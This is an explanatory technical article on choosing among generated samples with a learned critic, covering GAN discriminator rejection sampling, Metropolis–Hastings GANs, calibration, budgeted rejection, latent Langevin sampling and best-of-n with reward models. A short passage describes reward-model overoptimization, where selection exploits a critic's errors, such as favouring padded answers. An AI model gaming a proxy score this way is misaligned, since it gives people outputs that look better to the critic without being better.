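# Selecting samples with a learned critic: GAN discriminators and best-of-n with reward models

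## What is a learned critic, and how can it choose among generated samples?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new examples of some kind of data, such as photographs or answers to questions. Most generative models sample randomly, so repeated runs on the same request give different results, some better than others. One simple way to improve the output without changing the model is to generate several results and use a critic, a second network trained to score generated samples, to decide which to keep. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups of image researchers used the discriminator of a generative adversarial network as the critic. Developers of language models use a reward model. In both cases, the samples come from a base distribution, which is the distribution of the generative model's outputs before selection.

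### Discriminators

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks that train together. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector z, into a sample such as an image. The discriminator takes a real or generated sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to label real and generated samples more accurately and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator mislabels its samples more often. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving in response to the other.

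They also worked out where this ought to end. Write $p_{data}(x)$ for how likely an image x is among real images and $p_g(x)$ for how likely it is among the generator's. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If the generator reproduces the data exactly, the two quantities are equal everywhere and the formula gives 1/2 for every image. The discriminator then does no better than chance at separating real images from generated ones, and its scores can't help choose among samples.

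Real training generally doesn't reach that point. The proof assumes that one can adjust the probability distributions directly, but engineers adjust the weights of neural networks, and according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs, the proof does not apply to that case. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives a toy example of training that fails to converge. One player changes x to minimize xy, the other changes y to minimize −xy, and both use gradient descent. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, but the players circle that point without reaching it. A worse problem is mode collapse, in which the generator puts most of its probability on a few kinds of image and loses the variety of the data.

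Training tends to produce an imperfect generator and a discriminator that can still tell the generator's images from real ones. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) suggests several reasons why training doesn't pass the discriminator's useful information on to the generator. The theory's assumptions fail for networks of finite size, and people may stop training too early because computing time is expensive. It may also be harder to model a distribution than to detect that another model of it is inaccurate.

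The information still held in the discriminator is a density ratio, which measures how many times more likely a sample is under one distribution than under another. Rearranging the formula above gives this ratio as $p_{data}(x)/p_g(x) = D^*(x)/(1 - D^*(x))$. Suppose the discriminator sees real and generated images in equal numbers and gives one image a probability of 0.8 of being real. If that probability is accurate, the image is four times as likely among real images as among generated ones, so the generator makes too few like it. At 0.2, the ratio is one quarter, so the generator makes four times as many such images as it should.

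### Reward models

For language models, the critic is usually learned from human preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. In the usual procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, since comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In an example from the PRISM dataset, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers that answer.

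A reward model turns many such choices into a score. Its builders typically take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts words, and put in a layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and a response. They then fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula gives 50% if the two scores are equal, about 73% for a lead of 1, and about 88% for a lead of 2. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made.

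The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. To make different reward models comparable, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each model's scores so that the base distribution's average was 0. The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on a single scale of quality. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this is unreasonable for data pooled from many raters, as large preference datasets are.

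### Why a critic can help a model that stays the same

Selecting samples with a critic assumes that judging a sample is easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. A proposed route is quick to check, but finding one in a large network can be very hard. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this task, with reward models built on a small language model, to separate the ability to verify from the ability to generate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects the gap to two older ideas, the distinction between recognition and recall in the psychology of memory and the P versus NP question in computer science.

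Some of the better evidence that the gap matters for language models comes from Swamy and colleagues. They asked why training a language model through a reward model tends to work better than training it directly on the same preference data, even though the extra step can only lose information. Of the explanations they tested, the best supported was that, on many problems, a good reward model is simpler to learn than a good generator. This can hold even when the two networks have the same architecture and size, as they often do.

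This tendency has exceptions. *The Future of Facts* cites work in which models generated better than they verified, and work in which the benefit of verification was fragile because the verifier was imperfect. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the condition for when a critic helps by choosing between two responses, the smallest case of best-of-n. Average quality improves if and only if the responses differ in quality and the critic ranks them better than chance, with pairs weighted by their difference in quality. Suppose every pair has one response of quality 0.4 and one of quality 0.8. Picking at random yields 0.6 on average, and a critic that is right three times in four yields 0.7. If the two responses are always equally good, even a perfect critic can't improve the average.

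### Three ways to use the score

One can accept each sample with a probability that rises with its score, and draw again after a rejection. Statisticians call this rejection sampling when the probability is proportional to the sample's density ratio, and if the ratios are exact, the accepted samples follow the target distribution. Chance matters because real data also contain the kinds of samples that the generator makes too often, so some of those should be kept.

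With a GAN, one can also change the latent vector z from which an image is generated. The discriminator's score changes smoothly with z, so one can calculate which small change to z would raise the score. *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (Che, Zhang et al., 2020) takes many such steps, adding some random noise to each. This improves a poor sample instead of discarding it, as rejection would.

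The remaining way is best-of-n, which draws n samples, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the choice. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer, often use related techniques.

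That chapter's title can mislead readers who come from statistics, because "rejection sampling" seldom means the random accept-or-reject rule in RLHF papers. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as "also known as rejection sampling or reranking". Lambert uses the name for a different procedure, in which developers score many responses, keep the top ones and fine-tune the model on them. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but like Lambert's procedure it has no standard that a response must meet, so if all n responses are bad, it returns the least bad one. The name is best kept for the statistical procedure.

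### How far selection moves the output, and toward what

All selection changes the odds of what comes out, and the usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution q and a base distribution p it is

$$KL(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

or in words, the average logarithm of the density ratio over samples from the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly in one run out of four, and selection lets all the correct answers through and nothing else. Each correct answer is now four times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is ln 4, about 1.39 nats. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence from n alone.

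KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when selection makes a rare answer much more likely. If selection raises one answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, the KL divergence is only about 0.014 nats, even though that answer is now ten times as likely. Some analyses therefore measure selection pressure by the largest density ratio instead.

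None of this shows whether the output got better. That depends on the true reward, which is the quality the critic's makers want it to measure. For a model that summarizes news articles, the true reward might be how accurate and useful a careful reader finds the summary. People's judgments are expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao and colleagues used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward in their experiments. They called this score the gold reward and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on the 6-billion-parameter model's choices.

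A critic that learned from limited data makes errors, and selection can exploit them by favoring outputs that score well because of the critic's mistakes rather than their quality. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, best-of-n will tend to return padded ones, and a larger n offers more padded answers to choose from. Gao and colleagues wrote that too much optimization against a learned proxy, such as a discriminator or a reward model, eventually harms the real objective. They called this overoptimization. Their experiments used only reward models, so their claim about discriminators is a generalization they did not test.

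### Two yardsticks for images

Researchers have mostly evaluated GANs with two automatic measures, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Both use Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score. For each generated image x, the classifier outputs probabilities p(y|x) over the classes. A clear picture of one object should produce a confident prediction, and a varied set of pictures should spread over many classes. The score combines these two criteria as the exponential of the average KL divergence between p(y|x) and the overall class distribution p(y). Higher scores are better, and Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that they range from 1 to 1,000. Real ImageNet photographs scored between 63 and 66 in their tests. They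 also scored one set of real CIFAR-10 photographs with two implementations of the same network that were almost equally accurate as classifiers. The results differed by 11.5%, a larger gap than many published improvements.

The Inception Score never looks at real images for comparison. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, designed FID to repair that. It feeds real and generated images through Inception, takes 2,048 numbers per image from a late layer, and computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of each set. The distance between the two sets, with w marking the real one, is

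$$FID = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. When Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of faces, FID rose steadily as the damage increased, but the Inception Score did not track it reliably.

Selection can exploit flaws in FID. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) generated 250,000 images with an existing GAN and drew 50,000 of them using weights tuned to lower FID. On five datasets FID fell by 42% to 72%, which would normally count as a breakthrough, but the images showed no clear improvement. For faces, FID dropped from 5.30 to 1.78, while the same distance computed with CLIP, a network that was not trained on ImageNet labels, fell by only 4%. This experiment deliberately targeted FID, whereas selection with a discriminator does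 not optimize it directly. The result therefore shows how misleading an FID gain can be, but doesn't show that any particular method's gain was misleading.

Later work has criticized FID more strongly. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) tuned 512 images of visual noise to match the mean and covariance of real photographs, and the noise got a better FID (24.7) than 512 fresh real photographs (58.6). *FeaTok* (2026) reports that FID disagrees with human raters most at the low values that current image generators reach. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run, but when comparing quite different methods, they advise checking any gain with a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

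## How does a GAN's discriminator accept or reject the generator's samples?

After GAN training, engineers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator. Azadi and colleagues proposed discriminator rejection sampling (DRS), which keeps both and applies rejection sampling to the generator's images, using density ratios obtained from the discriminator.

### From the discriminator's output to an acceptance probability

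A discriminator first computes a number of any size, called the logit, and then squeezes it into a probability. With ℓ(x) for the logit of image x, the last step is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell(x)}}$$

Putting this into the density ratio of the best possible discriminator, $D^*(x)/(1 - D^*(x))$, gives

$$\frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_g(x)} = \frac{1/(1 + e^{-\ell^*(x)})}{e^{-\ell^*(x)}/(1 + e^{-\ell^*(x)})} = e^{\ell^*(x)}$$

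The logit of an ideal discriminator is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an image's probability density among real images to its density among generated ones. An image with a logit of 0 is equally likely in both groups, and an image with a logit of 1.39 is four times as likely among real images.

Rejection sampling also needs M, the largest density ratio of any image. If the image with that ratio has the logit $\ell^*_{max}$, the rule accepts x with probability

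$$a(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{M\,p_g(x)} = e^{\ell^*(x) - \ell^*_{max}}$$

Dividing by M ensures that no probability exceeds 1. To apply the rule, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the image if the number is below a(x).

This rule recovers the data distribution because $p_g$ cancels. The generator produces x with probability $p_g(x)$ and the rule accepts it with probability $p_{data}(x)/(M p_g(x))$, so the probability that x is both produced and accepted is $p_{data}(x)/M$. Since 1/M is the same for every image, the accepted images occur in the same proportions as real ones, and the overall acceptance rate is 1/M.

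Suppose a generator of animal pictures produces 90% dogs, 9% cats and 1% birds, while the real photographs are 45% dogs, 45% cats and 10% birds. If the pictures are otherwise perfect, the density ratios are 0.5 for dogs, 5 for cats and 10 for birds, so M, the largest ratio, is 10. The rule keeps 5% of the dogs, half of the cats and all of the birds. Out of 1,000 generated pictures, that leaves 45 dogs, 45 cats and 10 birds, the same proportions as in the real photographs.

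Azadi and colleagues reject the simpler method of discarding every image whose ratio falls below some threshold, because it can remove an entire kind of image. A threshold of 1 would remove all the dogs, and when they tried a threshold on toy data, it removed whole clusters.

### Where the ideal case breaks down

The derivation assumes that the generator can produce every image that occurs in the data and no others, and that the exact density ratios and M are known. Azadi and colleagues name five ways in which practice falls short of this:

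1. Real training doesn't reach the ideal discriminator, so the acceptance probabilities are not exactly proportional to the density ratios.
2. On large datasets, the generator and the data plainly don't cover the same images. If they overlap very little, the true ratio is 0 almost everywhere.
3. The training set is finite. A discriminator optimized all the way would give a nonzero output only on a vanishingly small set of images.
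4. Nobody can examine every possible image to find M.
5. Rejection sampling accepts too few samples when the data have many dimensions, as images do.

An ideal discriminator might be useless even if someone could build one, because it could reject almost everything the generator makes. Azadi and colleagues speculate that an ordinary, regularized discriminator is further from the ideal but overfits less to the training images. They also suppose that it can tell good images from bad ones even when neither would occur among real photographs. They admit that their best argument for using it to approximate the ideal discriminator is that it seems to work.

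*Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) gives this a little support. It uses a discriminator to set acceptance probabilities in a different statistical problem, and reports that 5 to 10 epochs of discriminator training between updates were typically enough, without full convergence. But when the discriminator is only approximate, the proof doesn't guarantee that the accepted images follow the data distribution.

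### The working algorithm and the shift γ

DRS begins by training the discriminator further while the generator stays fixed. Training ends when results on held-out images stop improving (early stopping). For their main experiment, Azadi and colleagues used the Self-Attention GAN (SAGAN), then the best published GAN for ImageNet. SAGAN's discriminator outputs a score that is not a probability, so they added one more layer on top and trained it to separate 10,000 generated images from 10,000 real ones.

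The program then generates 10,000 images and uses their highest logit to estimate $\ell^*_{max}$. If a later image has a higher logit, the program raises the estimate. Images judged before then had a slightly too high chance of acceptance, but the paper reports that increases in the estimate were rare and very small.

The low acceptance rate was a much bigger problem. Out of 20,000 generated images, 98.9% had an acceptance probability below 1 in 10,000. To raise these probabilities, Azadi and colleagues first rewrote each one as log-odds,

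$$F(x) = \ln\frac{a(x)}{1 - a(x)} = \ell^*(x) - \ell^*_{max} - \ln\left(1 - e^{\ell^*(x) - \ell^*_{max}}\right)$$

then subtracted a constant γ and converted the result back into a probability:

$$a_\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(F(x) - \gamma)}}$$

The paper's code also includes a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A strongly negative γ accepts everything and a strongly positive one rejects everything. For ImageNet, the paper sets γ for each batch to the 80th percentile of F. An image at that percentile then has a 50% chance of acceptance, and the fifth of the batch above it has a higher chance.

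The shift makes DRS practical by accepting more images, but it also shrinks the ratios between their acceptance probabilities. Suppose one image has an acceptance probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10,000. With γ = −9.21, which multiplies the odds by 10,000, the probabilities become 91% and 50%. Exact rejection sampling requires the first probability to be ten times the second, but it is now less than twice the second. The accepted images would therefore no longer follow the data distribution, even if the discriminator were perfect.

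### What DRS achieved

Azadi and colleagues generated 50,000 ImageNet images with and without DRS and repeated this four times. They used two versions of SAGAN: a reproduction of the published model and one they had improved by training it longer at a much lower learning rate.

| Generator | Inception Score without DRS | with DRS | FID without DRS | with DRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | 52.34 | 61.44 | 18.21 | 17.14 |
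| Improved SAGAN | 62.36 | 76.08 | 14.79 | 13.57 |

The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 13.75. Both measures improved for both generators, but the gains in FID were modest. For the original SAGAN, the extra training lowered FID by 3.42 and DRS lowered it by 1.07, so someone who could do only one of them would have done better to keep training.

The Inception Score of 76.08 is also higher than Barratt and Sharma's scores for real ImageNet photographs, though the comparison is loose because implementations differ. The high score may mean that DRS favors images that are easy for an ImageNet classifier to recognize, and the classifier did recognize accepted images more confidently than rejected ones. The DRS authors also thought the 100 images with the highest acceptance probabilities looked considerably better than the 100 with the lowest, with more coherent objects.

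The distribution of samples is easier to check on a toy problem, where the correct distribution is known. The data are points in a plane that form 25 round clusters on a five-by-five grid, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Azadi and colleagues counted a generated point as good if it lay within four standard deviations of a cluster's center. DRS raised the share of good points from 70% to 90%, averaged over five separately trained GANs. The number of clusters with at least one good point stayed at 24.8 on average. This count is a weak test of variety, because it includes a cluster with only one good point even though each cluster should hold 400 of the 10,000 points.

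### Comparing each image with the previous one

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2019), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, objected to both of the numbers that DRS requires. M can only be estimated from pilot samples, and γ changes the target distribution even when the discriminator is perfect. Their method, the MH-GAN, avoids both numbers by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and which Hastings generalized in 1970.

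The MH-GAN builds a chain of images. At each step it holds a current image $x_k$, draws a new image x′ from the generator, and moves to x′ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_{data}(x')/p_g(x')}{p_{data}(x_k)/p_g(x_k)}\right) = \min\left(1, \frac{D(x_k)^{-1} - 1}{D(x')^{-1} - 1}\right)$$

This form of Metropolis–Hastings always accepts a new image with a higher density ratio than the current one, and sometimes accepts one with a lower ratio. If it rejects the new image, it keeps the current one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that rejection sampling compares each draw with a global worst case, while this method compares it only with the current state. The method doesn't require M, because any M would cancel when the new image's density ratio is divided by the current one's.

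The chain approaches the data distribution because moves in opposite directions balance once it gets there. In the animal example, suppose the chain holds a dog 45% of the time and a bird 10% of the time, as in the real photographs. The generator proposes a bird in 1% of draws, and the chain always accepts a move from a dog to a bird, so this move happens in 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.45% of steps. The generator proposes a dog in 90% of draws, and the chain accepts a move from a bird to a dog with probability 0.5/10 = 0.05, so this move happens in 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.45% of steps. The same balance holds for every pair of animals, so the proportions stay correct.

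Chains of this kind usually take many steps before a bad starting point stops affecting their output. Turner and colleagues avoid this by starting each chain at a real photograph, which follows the data distribution by definition. The chain then runs through K proposals, often 640, and outputs only its final image. If it rejects every proposal, it restarts from a generated image, so the method never outputs the real photograph. They acknowledge that restarting could introduce some bias, but a large K makes restarts rare.

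"Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks" shows the harm done by the shift γ using one-dimensional data with four peaks and a generator that had lost one of them, apart from a thin tail of samples. With exact density ratios, the MH-GAN recovered the missing peak from that tail. DRS without the shift recovered part of the peak but needed a very large number of draws, and 10,000 pilot samples gave a poor estimate of M. DRS with the shift needed far fewer draws but missed the peak completely. On the 25-cluster grid, where the discriminator was a trained network, the divergence from a uniform distribution over the clusters was about one-fifth as large for the MH-GAN as for DRS.

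Neklyudov, Egorov and Vetrov (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings View on Variational Inference and Adversarial Training*, also treated a GAN's discriminator as a Metropolis–Hastings acceptance test. They proved that, with the same generator, the algorithm accepts at least as large a share of proposals as rejection sampling, which accepts 1/M of them. But the MH-GAN still needs many generated images for each one it returns, because each chain outputs one image no matter how many proposals it accepts. Turner and colleagues saw acceptance rates of 10% to over 20%, depending on how well the discriminator could separate real images from generated ones, yet a chain with K = 640 generates 640 images to return one. DRS on ImageNet kept 14% of images, or about one in seven, with γ at the 90th percentile. Most of the MH-GAN's gain in Inception Score came in the first 100 steps, with smaller gains up to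 about 400, so a shorter chain would save a good deal of computation.

### Calibration

Both methods depend on the values of the discriminator's probabilities, not just their ranking. An output of 0.90 implies a density ratio of 9 and an output of 0.99 implies a ratio of 99, so an error of nine percentage points near the top of the scale changes the ratio elevenfold. The probabilities therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the images to which the discriminator gives 0.9 should be real.

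Turner and colleagues tested this on held-out images. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one, they computed

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i \left(y_i - D(x_i)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_i D(x_i)\left(1 - D(x_i)\right)}}$$

The numerator of Z is the number of real images minus the number predicted by the discriminator's probabilities, and the denominator is the standard deviation expected from chance. For a calibrated discriminator, Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They trained a DCGAN, an early type of convolutional GAN, on CIFAR-10 and computed Z after each of 60 epochs. If the discriminator were calibrated, Z should have stayed within ±3.35 throughout, with 95% confidence. Instead, Z ranged from −77.57 to 48.98, so the discriminator badly overestimated the share of real images in some epochs and badly underestimated it in others.

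The discriminator's probabilities are easy to correct. Turner and colleagues set aside some data, for example 10% of the training images and an equal number of generated ones, and used it to fit a simple curve that converts the discriminator's raw output into an accurate probability. They tried logistic, isotonic and beta regression, which allow different curve shapes, and isotonic regression worked slightly better than the others. After the correction, Z stayed between −2.91 and 3.60.

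A large Z proves that a discriminator is miscalibrated, but a small one doesn't prove that it is calibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a discriminator gives 0.9 to images that are real 70% of the time and 0.1 to an equal number that are real 30% of the time, Z will be close to 0 even though both probabilities are wrong. The better evidence for the repair is that it improved the selected images. These are the Inception Scores for the DCGAN on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with 640 proposals per chain for the MH-GAN:

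| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN alone | 2.879 | 2.332 |
| DRS | 2.977 | 2.511 |
| DRS, calibrated | 3.073 | 2.869 |
| MH-GAN | 3.113 | 2.682 |
| MH-GAN, calibrated | 3.379 | 3.106 |

The calibrated MH-GAN did best on both datasets. On CelebA, calibrated DRS beat the uncalibrated MH-GAN, so accurate density ratios mattered at least as much there as the choice of acceptance rule. The CelebA scores are weaker evidence, though, because the Inception Score increases with variety across ImageNet's classes, and CelebA contains only faces.

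A small set of human judgments also favors MH-GAN over calibrated DRS. Turner and colleagues applied both methods to a progressive GAN, which produces large and often nearly photographic faces, and had five people mark distorted images. In a random sample of 16 cases, only the calibrated DRS image was distorted in seven, and only the MH-GAN image was distorted in one.

Calibration can't correct every density ratio, because it converts each raw output into one probability. Two images with the same raw output therefore get the same ratio, even if their true ratios differ. Ding, Wang and Welch (2019), in *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks*, object that DRS and the MH-GAN both depend on a nearly optimal discriminator, which GAN training rarely guarantees. Some GANs, such as the MMD-GAN, have no suitable discriminator, because the network in its place outputs a reconstructed image rather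 than a score that could be calibrated. Ding and colleagues instead train a separate small network to estimate the density ratio, using features from an image classifier. They report that this substantially outperformed both earlier methods on toy data and three image collections, with the same acceptance rules.

### The best rule for a fixed budget

The MH-GAN avoids γ by drawing many more images. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, start from the opposite end and ask which acceptance rule is best for someone who can afford only K draws, on average, for each image kept. The acceptance rate must then be at least 1/K. Among all the rules that satisfy this, they prove that the one whose output is closest to the data distribution is

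$$a_K(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{c_K}{M} \cdot \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right)$$

where the constant $c_K$ brings the average acceptance rate to exactly 1/K. The probability rises in proportion to the density ratio until it reaches 1 and stays there. If K is at least M, then $c_K$ is 1 and the rule is ordinary rejection sampling. Grover and colleagues had used the same formula in 2018 as a natural approximation, without a proof that it was optimal.

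The result holds for every f-divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence, so users don't have to decide which kind of error matters most. But the proof assumes a finite set of possible samples and exact density ratios.

The constant $c_K$ replaces γ and is easy to find by bisection. The program generates a set of images, computes their average acceptance probability for a trial value of $c_K$, and adjusts that value until the average is 1/K. In practice, M does not need to be known separately, since only the ratio $c_K/M$ matters.

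In the animal-picture example, exact rejection sampling needs ten draws per accepted picture. If the budget allows only four, the acceptance rate is 25%. The optimal rule then keeps every cat, every bird and one dog in six, which gives 60% dogs, 36% cats and 4% birds. DRS with γ tuned to the same acceptance rate gives about 67% dogs, 29% cats and 4% birds. The real mix is 45% dogs, 45% cats and 10% birds, so neither method matches it, but the optimal rule gets closer. DRS does worse because its acceptance probabilities bend away from the straight line well before they reach 1, so it rejects some cats and keeps more dogs instead.

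Neither method can produce more than 4% birds. Birds started at 1%, and an acceptance rate of 1/K can make an image at most K times as likely as it was under the generator. Verine and colleagues also prove the converse, that a budget of K is enough to produce any distribution whose density is never more than K times the generator's.

They tested the optimal rule on the 25-cluster grid with about 2.6 draws per accepted point. The share of good points was 55.8% for the generator alone, 89.9% with DRS, 90.0% with a two-step MH-GAN and 92.5% with the optimal rule. At this budget, the MH-GAN had no clear advantage over DRS and took about fourteen times as long. With BigGAN, a larger image generator, on CelebA, the optimal rule had a better FID than DRS across the budgets they tried. The rule also improved a diffusion model, a type of generator that turns noise into an image over many small steps.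 On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 1.97 to 1.57 when the rule kept a quarter of the images, though the share of realistic images hardly changed.

Verine and colleagues also trained the generator to account for the later selection. Because a filter will remove bad images, the generator can cover more of the data even if it produces more of them. Fine-tuning BigGAN on CelebA this way, with two draws per accepted image, lowered FID after selection from 9.33 to 3.74. As expected, the output covered more of the variety in the data but contained a smaller share of realistic images.

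K is an average, and a run can take much longer. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026), in *Uniform Race*, consider a limit of N draws, after which the program must return one of them. A low cap on the density ratios distorts the output, while a high cap makes the program likely to reject all N draws. The best compromise depends on ratios that may not appear among the draws. They prove that a Metropolis–Hastings chain started from a generated sample meets the error bound of the best cap without requiring that cap to be known. So the MH-GAN's rule, with that starting point, needs neither M nor a tuned constant.

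The same paper also shows that, with exact density ratios, the probability that the chain's output falls in any given set of images differs from the true probability by at most $(1 - 1/M)^N$. With N = 640 draws, this bound is practically zero for M = 10, but it is 0.94 for M = 10,000, which is almost no guarantee. No other rule that returns one of the N draws has a better worst case, because the draws may not include an important kind of image.

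Researchers have since applied these rules beyond GANs. *Diffusion Rejection Sampling* (2024) trains a discriminator to accept or reject the intermediate results at each step of a diffusion model. *Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the optimal budgeted rule to reinforcement learning for language models, where generating text often takes about 80% of the training resources. A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters generates the text used to train a model with 8 billion, and the rule drops words that the larger model would have been much less likely to generate. This method needs no discriminator, because both models output a probability for every word. Exact rejection sampling would still fail, because in a vocabulary of over 100,000 words and word fragments, at least one rare entry nearly always has an enormous density ratio. With the budgeted rule and some further corrections,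 the larger model learned about as well over 300 training steps as it did from its own text.

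## How does discriminator-driven latent sampling search for better samples?

Discriminator-driven latent sampling (DDLS), a method from Che and colleagues, uses the discriminator to adjust the latent vector z from which the generator G makes the image G(z). Rejection sampling and the MH-GAN can only choose among the images that the generator draws.

### A target distribution from both networks

DDLS aims at the same distribution as exact rejection sampling. Write d(x) for the discriminator's logit. If the discriminator is ideal, $e^{d(x)}$ is the density ratio between real and generated images, so multiplying $p_g(x)$ by it gives the data distribution. With a real discriminator, the products may not add up to 1 over all images, so one divides by a constant:

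$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_g(x)\,e^{d(x)}}{Z_0}$$

This is an energy-based model, a distribution of the form $e^{-E(x)}/Z$ in which a low energy E means a high probability.

Sampling images directly from this distribution is impractical. A GAN can draw images from $p_g$ but has no formula for the probability of a given image, and a search through all possible pixel values would take far too long. Che and colleagues avoid both problems with a lemma about rejection sampling. Suppose a program draws x from a distribution p, accepts it with probability r(x), and repeats this until it accepts something. The accepted samples then follow

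$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,r(x)}{\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)]}$$

People usually start with a target q and work out the acceptance rule r. The lemma goes the other way, from a rule to the distribution it produces. Che and colleagues apply it to latent vectors. These come from a prior distribution $p_0(z)$, usually a normal distribution, and rejection sampling accepts each with a probability proportional to $e^{d(G(z))}$. By the lemma, the accepted latents follow a distribution proportional to $p_0(z)\,e^{d(G(z))}$, which has the energy

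$$E(z) = -\ln p_0(z) - d(G(z))$$

Running the generator on latents from this distribution produces images that follow $p^*$. The unknown $p_g$ no longer appears, and both remaining terms are easy to compute.

In the animal example, this reweighting lowers the share of latents that produce dog images from 90% to 45% and raises the share that produce bird images from 1% to 10%, matching their shares in the real photographs.

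### One Langevin step

DDLS explores this distribution with Langevin dynamics, a method that repeatedly moves a little way downhill in energy and adds random noise. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the gradient of $-\ln p_0(z)$ is simply z, and one step is

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla_z d(G(z_i)) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}z_i + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,n_i$$

where ε is the step size and $n_i$ is a fresh vector of standard normal noise.

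The term with d moves the latent in the direction that raises the discriminator's score fastest. The next term, from the prior, shrinks the latent slightly, which keeps it similar to the latents used to train the generator. The noise makes the chain visit latents in proportion to their probability. Without it, the chain would climb to a nearby peak in probability and stay there, and many starting points would lead to the same image.

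Suppose the logit $d$ rises by 1 for every unit that z moves in one direction and depends on nothing else. Before selection, z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along that direction. Multiplying the prior by $e^{d}$ moves the mean to 1 and leaves the standard deviation at 1, so DDLS raises the average logit by 1 and keeps the variety. Without the prior term, the logit would rise indefinitely.

For CIFAR-10, Che and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps, starting with a step size of 0.01. At that size, the prior shrinks the latent vector by 0.5% per step, so with only the prior and noise acting, less than 1% of the starting vector would remain after 1,000 steps. The method is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps and an infinitely long run. A Metropolis–Hastings test after each step could correct the error from larger steps, but their algorithm omits it.

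### Results

The main tests used SN-GAN, which limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change. The table also includes the DCGAN from the MH-GAN experiments.

| Generator and data | Inception Score without DDLS | with DDLS | FID without DDLS | with DDLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN-GAN, CIFAR-10 | 8.22 | 9.09 | 21.7 | 15.42 |
| SN-GAN, ImageNet | 36.8 | 40.2 | not reported | not reported |
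| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 2.879 | 3.681 | not reported | not reported |
| DCGAN, CelebA | 2.332 | 3.372 | not reported | not reported |

Both DCGAN scores with DDLS are higher than the calibrated MH-GAN's. On CIFAR-10, SN-GAN with DDLS came close to BigGAN (9.22, with an FID of 14.73), which uses class labels. Calibrating the discriminator made little difference to the SN-GAN result, since DDLS reached a score of 9.05 and an FID of 15.76 without it. Che and colleagues describe the ImageNet experiment as preliminary, and they report no FID for it, which makes it weaker evidence.

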